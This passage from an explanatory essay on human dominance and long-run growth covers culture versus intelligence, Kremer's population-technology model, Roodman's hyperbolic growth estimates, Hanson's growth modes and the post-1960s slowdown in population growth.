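In most runs of the model, the society used up its resources and stalled. Unlimited growth was extremely rare and happened only when culture and problems shaped each other, with enough random change to prevent stagnation and enough selection to keep the culture effective. A society that gets very good at solving a fixed set of problems eventually has nothing left to improve. The model contains no individual minds, so it can't be used to test Morgan's idea about nested planning. It does suggest that a capable brain may not be enough for endless growth, and that the tools people make must also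 create new problems to solve, as cars created a need for roads, fuel and brakes. How rare endless growth would be in real societies is uncertain, because the model reduces problems to strings of digits.

### Intelligence, culture and cooperation

*Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) describes three kinds of explanation for human success. The traditional one credits the intelligence, imagination and creativity of individuals. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success*, credits cumulative culture. The zoologist Mark Moffett, in *The Human Swarm*, credits people's ability to cooperate in large groups of strangers. Carmel and colleagues regard culture and cooperation as complementary explanations.

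Timing is the best evidence for separating the effect of intelligence from the effects of accumulated knowledge and larger societies. According to Ben-Dor and Barkai, the brain began to grow about 2 million years ago, in phases with little change between them, and roughly doubled in size between the early members of the human genus and later *Homo sapiens*. It has shrunk somewhat since the end of the last ice age. Over the same period, people took up farming, built cities and multiplied from around 5 million to more than 8 billion. Brain size is a crude measure of intelligence, but nobody has found a biological improvement in human thinking that could account for this 1,600-fold increase, while knowledge and the size of societies both grew as the population did.

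Culture and cooperation are harder to separate because each makes the other more effective. Chimpanzee communities are so hostile to outsiders that a useful trick rarely spreads between them, except when a young female moves to a new group and takes it with her. In *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023) think that early humans became more tolerant of neighbouring groups, which let knowledge spread further and faster, and that this favoured bigger brains, better communication and more cooperation. *The origins of human cumulative culture* adds that specialization divides knowledge among a group's members. If one person makes nets and another makes medicines, the group can know more than any member could remember.

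Bonobos are evidence that tolerance between groups is not enough for technology to accumulate. Females share food and form alliances with members of other communities, and some customs spread between groups, yet bonobos use fewer tools than chimpanzees. Ants cooperate in enormous colonies, and leafcutter ants have farmed fungus for millions of years, but they have never developed metalwork. Large-scale cooperation can make a species abundant, as it has with ants, but without a growing stock of knowledge it does not give the species power over most others.

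Some psychologists argue that humans cooperate differently from apes. Tomasello and Moll describe an experiment in which an adult began a joint task with three young chimpanzees, and later with children of 18 and 24 months, then suddenly stopped. None of the chimpanzees tried to get the adult to start again, even when food was at stake, but every child did at least once. Tomasello and Moll take this to mean that the children had a shared goal and the chimpanzees did not. The experiment is weak evidence for a species difference because it involved only three chimpanzees. Leavens and colleagues also consider the comparison flawed and cite later studies as refuting it.

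If hunters caused the early extinctions of large animals, small bands with good weapons could already wipe out species on whole continents long before there were cities or states. Those bands must have cooperated, but probably on a scale not much larger than a wolf pack's or a chimpanzee community's. They also had a body of knowledge about weapons, fire and prey, which wolves lacked. Cooperation among strangers mattered much more to later dominance, such as converting most of the world's fertile land to human use.

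### Whether culture only expresses intelligence

Someone could accept all this and still argue that technology is an effect of human intelligence, so the two should not be treated as rival explanations. A chimpanzee raised in a library would not learn to read. In *The elephant in the room*, the psychologists Osiurak and Reynaud (2020) argue that research on tools and techniques has focused too much on imitation and teaching and too little on people's ability to reason about tools. Even Morgan and Feldman, who set out to explain what is special about human culture, end with a hypothesis about the mind.

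Culture like ours does need an unusual brain, but the brain may not have come first. Many animals can already learn from one another well enough to make small improvements. If early humans did the same and came to depend on their tools, those who learned better would have had more surviving children. Better learners would then have made better tools, which were harder to learn to make and so favored even better learners. The human brain would therefore be partly a product of earlier technology.

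Ben-Dor and Barkai distinguish a threshold, a problem of fixed size that a species solves once, from a gradient, a problem that grows because each solution makes the next problem harder. Learning to live on open ground could be a threshold, and having to master a growing body of knowledge could be a gradient. The gradient they favour is the decline in the size of prey. On this hypothesis, hunters depleted the largest animals and had to live on smaller ones, which were harder to catch in sufficient numbers, so they needed better weapons and better brains. If this is right, early human dominance was one of the causes of human intelligence. But thresholds and gradients could both have played a part, and from most of the evidence about stone tools we cannot yet tell steady pressure from a series of separate changes.

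Which cause best explains human dominance also depends on the comparison. Any explanation of why humans dominate chimpanzees has to include the brain, because a chimpanzee cannot absorb human technology. But the brain poorly explains why humans today are so much more dominant than humans 50,000 years ago, since it has hardly changed in a way that would help. It also poorly explains why groups of people living at the same time differ enormously in their power over nature, which varies with the tools they have.

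### How much of dominance technology explains

If intelligence explains human dominance, technology is the means by which intelligent animals get what they want. On this account, technology explains little about why humans rather than chimpanzees became dominant, but much about when they did and how far their dominance went. People had large brains for hundreds of thousands of years while remaining a tiny part of the living world. So even if intelligence is the root cause, the dominance visible in the total weight of livestock and the loss of whales came through technology.

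On the cumulative-culture account, technology explains most of human dominance, including part of the difference between human and ape minds. It does not explain all of it, because people also inherit and build on language, marriage rules and ideas of fairness, which affect how well a group can use its tools. But tools such as spears, ploughs and engines are what directly affect other species. Vehicles account for about six-sevenths of all human movement, and no custom or law could replace them.

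Technology has the smallest role in the account that attributes human dominance to cooperation, particularly since the rise of farming. Making a plough takes a smith, using a harpoon from a ship takes a crew, and organizing large numbers of people takes more than a technique. Cooperation seems to matter even more for controlling nature. Edward Jenner introduced a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the disease persisted until governments agreed to a coordinated campaign in the second half of the twentieth century. Still, without technology, people today would lose most of their power over nature within weeks, however well they cooperated, because foraging cannot feed 8 billion people.

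## How population and technology drove growth before 1800

Before about 1800, better technology mostly increased the population and did little to raise incomes. World population rose from about 5 million in 5000 BC to about 900 million in 1800, yet the average standard of living seems to have risen very little over thousands of years, as Jones (1999) notes in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) explained this population growth with a model that assumes that technology limits how many people the land can support and that more people have more new ideas.

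### Kremer's model

In the model, total output Y depends on the level of technology A, the population p and the amount of land T:

Y = A p^a T^(1−a)

The exponent a is between 0 and 1, so each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Kremer suggests that land's exponent, 1 − a, is at most about one-third, partly because landlords who rent out land for a share of the crop usually take less than half. If a is 2/3, doubling the number of people on a fixed area raises output by only about 59 per cent, and output per person falls by about 21 per cent.

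The total amount of land is fixed, so T can be set to 1. Dividing output by population gives income per person, y:

y = A / p^(1−a)

The Malthusian assumption is that population grows when income per person is above some level ȳ and shrinks when income is below it. Economists call ȳ subsistence, but it need not mean near-starvation. It is whatever income keeps births and deaths in balance, and it can differ between societies. In the long run, population reaches the size at which income equals ȳ:

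p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−a))

With a = 2/3, the exponent 1/(1−a) is 3, so population is proportional to the cube of technology. If technology doubles, population rises eightfold and income per person returns to its original level, because A and p^(1/3) have both doubled. World population rose 64-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1100, from 5 million to 320 million. By the same arithmetic, this required only a fourfold increase in the output people could get from a given amount of land and labour.

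The assumption about ideas rests on their being nonrival, which means that everyone can use an idea at once without using it up. Every farmer in the world can use the same method of storing grain, unlike a sack of grain, which only a few people can eat. Inventing the method takes the same effort whether ten people or ten million use it.

Population size matters because everyone can eventually use an improvement that one person thinks of. If one person in a million thinks of a useful improvement each year, 5 million people produce 5 improvements a year and 500 million produce 500. A population a hundred times larger might also make a hundred times as many ploughs, but each farmer would have no more ploughs than before.

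Kremer assumes that a person's chance of inventing something is the same in a large population as in a small one, and that each invention improves technology by a certain percentage. If g is the average contribution per person, then:

growth rate of A = g p

With a = 2/3, a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises population by about 3 per cent, so population grows three times as fast as technology:

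growth rate of p = g p / (1−a) = 3 g p

The population growth rate is therefore proportional to population size. If 10 million people increase by 0.01 per cent a year, then 100 million people increase by 0.1 per cent a year. At those rates, the smaller population would double in about 7,000 years and the larger in about 700. Growth did become faster over the long run, though economists dispute how smoothly. Kremer puts average population growth at under 0.00073 per cent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037 per cent from then until AD 1, and 0.073 per cent from AD 1 to 1600.

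The conclusion holds even if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of improving it by a percentage. The growth rate would then be proportional to p^(2/3), so larger populations would still grow faster, but by a smaller margin.

### Why constant technology would have meant no growth

If nobody invents anything, g is zero and A never changes. Population settles at the size that A can support. If a plague then kills half the people, the survivors have twice as much land each and their incomes rise by about 26 per cent. They have more surviving children until the population returns to its old size. Biologists similarly describe animal populations with a fixed food supply, whose growth slows to zero as they near their limit.

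A single invention would not have changed this for long. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, show why with a model in which every child has one parent and adults spend a fixed share of their income on children. Suppose that share is a quarter and each surviving child costs 100 units of income. An adult who earns 400 then raises exactly one child, and the population is steady. A better plough might raise income to 600, so that each adult raises one and a half children. But as the population grows, each person has less land, and income falls back to 400. The population then stops growing, though it remains permanently larger. Sustained population growth therefore requires repeated improvements.

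People could also increase their numbers by moving into empty land with the tools they already had. But in the model, doubling the land only doubles the number of people it can support, so this growth ends when the land runs out.

### More people at the same income

Ashraf and Galor tested the Malthusian assumption by comparing countries between AD 1 and 1500. They used the date when farming began in each place as a proxy for its later technology, because places that farmed early had a head start in metalworking, writing and transport. Across 147 countries, a 1 per cent longer history of farming was associated with a population about 1.1 per cent denser in 1500, after controlling for land quality, latitude and access to water. The effects on income per person were about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

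Regions that began farming early might have had some other advantage that also made their populations denser. To check, Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication that each region had in prehistory, which affected when farming began but had little to do with later harvests. The effect of early farming on population density remained. The same check was not possible for income because too few countries have early income figures.

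The population figures are a more serious problem. Kremer took most of his from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978, as did Ashraf and Galor. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* objects that many of the atlas's estimates are little more than guesses, which McEvedy and Jones half admitted when they wrote that they hadn't "just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." The paper also objects that they often inferred a population from their view of the economy.

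This weakens Ashraf and Galor's test more than Kremer's argument. If McEvedy and Jones assumed that places with better technology had denser populations, a study using their figures would find that pattern whether or not it existed. Kremer points out that McEvedy and Jones seem to have imagined population jumping after a major invention and then levelling off, which differs from his model. But nobody can say how far the errors in the atlas favour one theory or another.

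England has much better records. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used wages and population to estimate productivity there from 1250 to 1870. Between 1300 and 1450, the Black Death and later plagues halved England's population, and real wages rose substantially. By 1630 the population had recovered and wages had fallen, leaving both almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown, the same number of people would have earned more.

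Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth in England was zero before 1600, but their estimates are imprecise enough to allow for the very slow growth in Kremer's account. World population rose from 360 million in 1200 to 425 million in 1500, which with a = 2/3 implies that technology improved by only about 6 per cent in three centuries.

Population adjusted slowly to changes in income. A doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and a century after a plague, more than half of the population shortfall would still have remained. Wages could therefore stay well above their usual level for generations. Incomes drifted back towards subsistence, but at any given time many people earned above or below that level.

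Kremer uses the slow adjustment of population to explain how the Malthusian economy ended. With a = 2/3, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income per person from rising. When technology improves by 0.02 per cent a year, population can easily grow by the required 0.06 per cent. When technology improves by 1 per cent a year, population would have to grow by 3 per cent, which few societies have managed, so incomes rise. Richer people eventually have fewer children, and incomes then rise even faster.

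### Regions that the sea separated

If more people produce more inventions, larger populations should develop technology faster. Comparing countries that trade or fight with each other cannot test this, because those countries also share ideas. Kremer notes that Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) despite having fewer people, because it can use inventions from everywhere.

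The end of the last ice age provided a better test. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges, almost ending contact between the Old World (Africa, Asia and Europe), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island. Kremer assumed these regions started with similar technology and population densities, so the largest had the most people and therefore the most potential inventors. He then compared them in about 1500, just after Columbus had reconnected the Americas with the Old World.

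The five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World was first, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farms, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, as were Tasmanians, who had fewer kinds of tools. On Flinders Island, the smallest region, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

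The table gives Kremer's figures and the population densities that his model produces.

| | Land (million km²) | People in 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model matches the Old World figures only because Kremer chose the value of g to fit them. That value is about six times higher than the one he got by fitting the model to world population over time, and even with it the model predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density.

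Four regions can be ranked in 24 orders, so the chance of technology matching land area by luck is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. Luck is therefore unlikely. The main rival explanation is some other factor that tends to come with a large landmass, which would produce the same ranking.

Crops and livestock are the most plausible candidate. The geographer Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs and Steel* that Eurasia had far more plants and animals worth domesticating than other continents, and that its east–west shape let farming spread through similar climates. This could be compatible with Kremer's explanation, because better crops feed more people and more people have more ideas. But it could also mean that Eurasia would have led even without more inventors. The Americas were settled much later than the Old World and may still have been filling up in 10,000 BC, contrary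 to Kremer's assumption of equal density. A late start cannot explain Australia, which people had reached tens of thousands of years earlier, but more than half of Australia is too dry to support many people.

Kremer's figure for Australia is probably much too low. James Cook University's *Modelling reveals Sydney’s 1789 smallpox outbreak killed as many as 220,000* gives a possible death toll larger than Kremer's total for the whole continent. A separate estimate puts the precolonial population at about 2.5 million, or 0.33 people per square kilometre. Australia would still rank below the Americas, but its density would be about ten times what the model produces.

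Genetic evidence supports Kremer's account of slow population growth in Australia better than the head counts do. *Indigenous Australian genomes show deep structure and rich novel variation* estimates that the populations studied stayed small and stable for most of the past 6,000 years, while populations in Europe and Asia grew steadily. The estimates come from a few communities, and they measure the number of ancestors who contributed genes to later generations, which is usually well below the number of people alive at the time.

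### Tests on other societies

Five regions are too few to settle the question, so researchers have looked for the same pattern among smaller societies. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* finds that, around the time of early European contact, Pacific islands with small populations had simpler tools for fishing and gathering seafood. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* finds that, among 40 small farming and herding groups, larger populations had more kinds of tools for getting food, and their tools had more parts in total. The risk of running out of food made no clear difference.

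Among hunter-gatherers, however, the risk of food running out predicts the complexity of tools better than population density does, according to *Expanding the causal menu*. The paper also reports that more than two-thirds of all tests have failed to support the effect of population. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject population as an explanation for changes in the archaeological record.

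An experiment with paper planes suggests one reason why a larger population might not help technology improve. The planes flew further over the generations when participants could copy one earlier design, but not when they could copy two or four. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* suggests that the extra designs overloaded people's memory. But a small, short experiment cannot reproduce what happens when millions of people try things over centuries.

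These negative results are weaker evidence against Kremer's model than they appear, because most come from studies that measured the size of the local group. The model concerns everyone who can exchange ideas, and a band of 50 hunters with many neighbours can borrow tools from all of them. Islands provide a better test because researchers know more about who was in contact with whom.

Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, compared the effects of world population and state population on military technology. They recorded which of 46 military technologies, such as crossbows and chain mail, societies in 35 parts of the world used in each century over almost 10,000 years. World population predicted later military technology, while the population of a society's own state had no detectable effect. Nearness to the Silk Roads, the trade routes across Asia, also predicted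 it, as did the spread of iron and cavalry. The findings fit Kremer's idea that inventions travel. But world population was the same for all 35 places at any one date, so Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out the effect of some other worldwide change that rose along with it.

### What the model leaves out

The evidence suggests that before 1800 population growth depended on technology, and that technological growth depended at least partly on population. Technology's effect on population is better established. Other factors also mattered, and Kremer's model leaves out several of them.

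Climate can reduce a population without anyone losing knowledge. The archaeologist Alan Williams estimated that cold, extremely dry conditions cut Australia's population by about 60 per cent between roughly 21,000 and 18,000 BC, according to PBS. In Kremer's model, that would be like losing 60 per cent of the usable land, but he keeps the amount of land constant.

Disease and war also change population directly. Kremer treats the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, which reduced China's population from about 115 million to 86 million, as temporary disturbances to the long-run trend. That is reasonable for the world over thousands of years but not for a particular society. England's survivors earned more after the plague because they had more land each, but in Australia smallpox arrived with colonists who took the land.

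Institutions, such as laws and property rights, affect how much people invent and how well they use what others have invented. Kremer accepts that institutions matter more than population for differences between countries over short periods. By his figures, China had about 160 million people in 1600 and Europe about 100 million, so population alone cannot explain why sustained growth began in Europe. Bouscasse and colleagues find that English productivity started to rise in about 1600, almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688 strengthened Parliament against the Crown. They suggest earlier causes, including printing, the decline of feudalism and wider trade.

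A also includes the effects of institutions. In a model like this, it stands for everything that raises output from the same land and labour, so a land reform counts as an improvement in technology just as a new plough does. Growth in the model requires a rise in A, but that does not prove that every rise in A came from tools and the knowledge of how to use them.

Energy changed the economy in a way that Kremer's formula cannot represent. Before steam power, most energy came from the land, as food for workers, fodder for horses and wood for fires. Coal and steam engines made output depend much less on land, so extra people pushed incomes down less. Doubling the population cuts income per person by 21 per cent if the land exponent is one-third, but by only 7 per cent if it is one-tenth. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution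 to this reduced dependence on land. Growth still depended on technology, since steam engines are technology, but they weakened land's limit on incomes as well as raising A.

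## Whether growth sped up steadily or in jumps

If more people produce more ideas, and more ideas support more people, growth should have sped up gradually over thousands of years. Historians more often describe long periods of slow growth that ended fairly abruptly, first with farming and then with the Industrial Revolution. A steady acceleration would be a reason to expect growth to speed up again, while two or three jumps are a much weaker guide to future growth.

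In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a famous extrapolation of steadily accelerating growth. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the previous 2,000 years, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

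### Growth that depends on size

Their curve is one case of an equation that later researchers have also used:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the population or the economy, s is a constant that sets the general pace, and B determines how strongly the growth rate responds to size. The table shows growth for three values of B if the first doubling takes 100 years.

| B | Growth rate when size doubles | Length of successive doublings (years) | Time to infinity |
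|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 100, 100, 100 | Never |
| 0.55 | Rises 46 per cent | 100, 68, 47 | About 315 years |
| 1 | Doubles | 100, 50, 25 | 200 years |

With B = 0, growth is exponential, like savings at a fixed interest rate. With B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's model of population. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes 100 years, infinitely many fit into 200. If B is between 0 and 1, growth speeds up more gently, but the curve still reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth with any B above 0 is hyperbolic in the sense used here, though some writers use the word only for B = 1.

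### The doomsday curve

Fruit flies in a jar multiply more slowly as they crowd one another. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot thought people were different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with its surroundings and grows faster. Their best fit was:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The estimate of 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, with a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. November 13 was also von Foerster's birthday. An exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of about 1.01, so the fit was very close to simple proportionality.

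The formula worked well for a generation. For 1993 it gives about 5.5 billion people, as demographers recorded. But it gives more than 25 billion for 2020, while the United Nations estimated only 8.2 billion for 2024, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) points out. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." Population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, three years after the paper came out.

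### Roodman's model of world output

Like population, world output might grow hyperbolically. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied this idea to the value of everything people produce in a year, which he estimated by multiplying population by income per person. In 1990 prices, his estimate for 10,000 BC is 1.6 billion dollars, from 4 million people at a subsistence income of 400 dollars a year. His estimate for 2019 is 73.6 trillion dollars.

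Earlier researchers mostly drew a smooth curve through such figures and treated the gaps as error. But a plague or a lucky invention affects everything that comes after it, so Roodman's model adds a random shock at every moment, and each shock changes the size from which later growth starts. In one simulated history somebody invents the wheel a thousand years early, and in another nobody ever invents it. The model also allows for decay, since societies can lose what they have built. Roodman then looked for the values of s, B, the decay rate and the size of the shocks that made the recorded figures most probable, calculating the probability of each figure from the one before it.

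His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. If the model and the data are sound, that rules out both a constant growth rate (B = 0) and a growth rate proportional to size (B = 1). In half of the simulations starting from 2019 output, output reaches infinity by 2047, and the modeled chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

The result holds under several changes to the data. Roodman gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. Lowering or raising all the figures by their estimated uncertainty moved the median date only to 2050 or 2043. Adding older data, or using every year since 1950 instead of every tenth, gave values of B from 0.43 to 0.63 and dates from 2041 to 2073. But the model does badly over much longer periods. Fitted to data going back a million years, it gives early humans a 98 per cent chance of never taking off. Roodman suggests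 that either people were lucky or the model leaves out something important, and he prefers to start in 10,000 BC, after language had changed how people pass on ideas.

Roodman does not expect the infinite output that the model predicts. Real inventions take time to spread, so an equation that works at growth of 1 per cent a year may fail at 1 per cent an hour. People would also change how much they save and invest as their circumstances changed, which the model ignores. And production needs energy and materials, which are limited on Earth. When Roodman simulated an economy that used up its natural resources as it grew, growth sped up and then output collapsed to zero. He takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its last two centuries suggest, and that growth could speed up greatly or go into reverse.

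Roodman thinks steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. If population, capital and technology all depend on output, then in most versions of the standard growth model output either accelerates or shrinks. Economists get constant growth by assuming that some input grows at a constant rate. Yet income per person in the United States has grown at about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, while population growth there has fallen to a quarter of its former rate. Roodman allows that this steady growth could be a temporary departure from acceleration. Two centuries is a long time for such a departure to last, though short compared with 12,000 years.

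The model's errors suggest that it misses something. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, it gave about a one-in-ten chance of output being as high as it was in 1820. That error alone is not very remarkable, but output was also above the model's typical prediction in 1870 and 1913, and from 1960 output fell further and further below the prediction. If growth had accelerated steadily with random shocks, high and low errors would be mixed together. Roodman tested for runs of errors in the same direction and found that they were very unlikely to be due to chance.

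With his preferred values, the world economy should have been growing at about 7 per cent a year in 2019, given its size, but it was growing at about 3 per cent.

### A prediction worked by hand

The effect of B is easier to see with two periods from the population table that Jones took from Kremer. World population rose from 14 million in 3000 BC to 27 million in 2000 BC, growth of about 0.066 per cent a year. In 1750 it was 720 million, about 51 times the figure for 3000 BC. The growth rate that the equation predicts for 1750 to 1800 is therefore 0.066 per cent multiplied by 51^B.

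| | Growth per year, 1750–1800 |
|---|---|
| Predicted with B = 1 | 3.4 per cent |
| Predicted with B = 0.55 | 0.57 per cent |
| Recorded (720 to 900 million) | 0.45 per cent |

Simple proportionality predicts a growth rate more than seven times too high. At the predicted 3.4 per cent a year, population would have doubled in about 20 years, rather than the roughly 155 years implied by the recorded rate. The prediction with B = 0.55 is only about a quarter too high.

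Roodman estimated the value of 0.55 from output, so applying it to population needs some justification. Before 1800, output and population grew at nearly the same rate because income per person changed little. He also fitted the model to population and got a B of 0.56, with a standard error of 0.07. Kremer had found a value of 1 or somewhat more with a simpler statistical method. Roodman's estimate is closer to two-thirds, the value of B in the version of Kremer's model where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology.

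A single comparison proves little, though, and this one happens to support Roodman. If we start from growth between 1000 and 500 BC, when population doubled from 50 to 100 million, B needs to be only about 0.4 to match the record for 1750 to 1800. If we start from the first thousand years AD, it needs to be about 1.6. The table shows no population growth between AD 200 and 400, so no value of B would work from that starting point.

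### How good the early figures are

These contradictions could come from real plagues and famines, or from bad data. Roodman, like Kremer, relied on McEvedy and Jones's atlas for the period from 10,000 BC to the Middle Ages, and the atlas contains many guesses. Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, since writers have copied and adjusted one another's figures.

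The output data are not much of an independent check, because for most of history they are population data with small adjustments. Economists have estimates of income per person for AD 1, 1000 and 1500. For the years in between, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population, although he notes that the two probably moved in opposite directions in Europe after the Black Death. Between 10,000 BC and 1500, his figure for income per person increases by a little over half, while population increases about 110-fold.

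Roodman took his margins of uncertainty from a database that climate researchers use. The margins are plus or minus 100 per cent for 10,000 BC, 75 per cent for AD 1, 25 per cent for 1700 and 1 per cent for 2000.

An error well within those margins is enough to remove the acceleration before 1500. If 170 million people were alive in AD 1, the usual estimate, population grew by about 0.037 per cent a year over the previous 10,000 years and 0.061 per cent a year over the next 1,500. If the true number was 250 million, the rates become 0.041 and 0.035 per cent, and growth slowed slightly. We therefore cannot tell from these figures whether growth was speeding up between the beginning of farming and the early modern period. But growth since 1800 has been faster than anything before it by far more than any plausible error could explain.

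### Separate growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) treats the world economy as a sum of parts, each growing at its own constant rate, rather than as a single accelerating curve. Suppose an old economy of size 1,000 doubles every 900 years, and a new one of size 1 doubles every 15. For more than a century, hardly anyone measuring the total would notice the new economy. It overtakes the old one after about 152 years, and the total's growth rate soon jumps to nearly the faster rate, even though neither part has sped up.

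Hanson fitted four such parts to estimates of world output since 2 million BC.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

Hanson's curve has an average error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. But his model has an advantage in this comparison, because it has eight adjustable numbers (four starting sizes and four doubling times) and the hyperbola has three. The mode that doubles every 58 years is also awkward. Hanson thinks it appears only because the move from farming to industry was too gradual for a simple sum of modes to reproduce. He prefers a version with three modes that can blend into one another, but in that version industry doubles every 6.3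 years and overtakes farming only in 2020. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, so there is little sign of such fast growth yet.

Even if growth sped up in jumps, it could speed up again. Each of Hanson's main growth modes grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before, and he suggested that another might arrive within a century, with the economy doubling every week or two. In a revised version, Hanson (2000) shortened the doubling time to days. The evidence is weak, as he acknowledged, because it consists of a few transitions, and the oldest depends on guesses about the Stone Age population. One of his calculations, assuming each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, gave 1976 and 1996 as possible dates for the next jump.

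Growth in productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, may also have sped up in jumps. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If it rises by 1 every year, growth is 2 per cent when the level is 50 but only 1 per cent when the level is 100. In Philippon's model, the yearly increase became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report the same additive pattern across countries and periods, and find that professional forecasters' predictions fit it too. If they are right, the percentage growth rate falls slowly between rare jumps, which fits neither Roodman's curve nor Hanson's constant rates.

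### Garfinkel's objection and the replies

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel examines the data behind Kremer's claim that the economy's growth rate has been proportional to its size since farming began. He reports that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted the growth equation to the population figures up to 1700, he got an exponent between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean no acceleration, as well as values that would mean quite strong acceleration. Garfinkel puts little weight on the estimate because the data are so poor.

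He thinks a single change in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution explains the record at least as well. Foragers, farmers and industrial workers depend on very different sources of growth. Farmers could increase output without a new idea each time, by clearing land, breeding more draught animals or planting crops that others had domesticated. Part of the population growth between 1500 and 1800 may have come from American crops such as maize and potatoes, which reached the Old World after Columbus. Their arrival was a large one-off gain, although better ships made it possible.

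Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong hypothesis. Rejecting B = 1 does not reject hyperbolic growth, because any B above zero eventually leads to infinity. This is a good point about the title of Garfinkel's essay, but it does not make the early data reliable. Roodman agreed that growth may have come in episodes, and that these may all be over. He was impressed by research Garfinkel had collected on radiocarbon dates, which suggests that population surged in different regions at different times as intensive farming began.

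The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended gradual acceleration more strongly in an exchange below Garfinkel's essay. He argued that a theory with several growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. He added that growth seems to have risen gradually from 1500 to the present, the period with the best data, and that a few abrupt changes explain this rise badly. He also distrusts the radiocarbon evidence, because people may leave more datable remains when they change how they live, even if the population stays the same. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries could look gradual in world totals as new methods spread from one country to the next.

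The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a jump that takes 300 years is hard to tell apart from a brief stretch of steady acceleration. The data for the preceding 10,000 years are also too poor to show whether growth was already speeding up. The errors in Roodman's model come in runs of high and low values, which makes a purely smooth acceleration less likely but does not show how many jumps there were.

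### The slowdown since the 1960s

The slowdown of the last 60 years is much better documented. World population growth fell from its peak of about 2.3 per cent a year to below 1 per cent by 2020, according to Mediafax's *Sfârșitul lumii, calculat pentru vineri, 13 noiembrie 2026* (2026). Women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. The causes include easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the move to cities, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* explains. Rapid mid-twentieth-century growth came largely from falling death rates, especially among children, and those gains slowed as births fell. The United Nations expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

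Technology probably helped cause the fall in births. The economist Oded Galor argues that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. In a Malthusian economy better technology led to more people, but it now seems to lead to fewer births.

For any value of B above zero, the simple equation for population requires the growth rate to rise whenever population rises. Since 1963 population has grown from 3.2 billion to 8.3 billion while its growth rate has more than halved, so the equation does not fit. Roodman's separate fit to population still reaches infinity, but its median date is 2175, more than a century later than the date for output, probably because fertility fell.

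Kremer's theory is easier to defend, because it always allowed that population would stop keeping pace once people became rich enough. But its claim that more people produce more ideas still applies. The world has more than twice as many people as in 1963, so technology and incomes should be improving faster than they were then. They do not seem to be, since world income per person grew by about 2.9 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973 and by about 1.9 per cent between 1973 and 2019. One possible reason is that new ideas have become harder to find, so each researcher achieves less.

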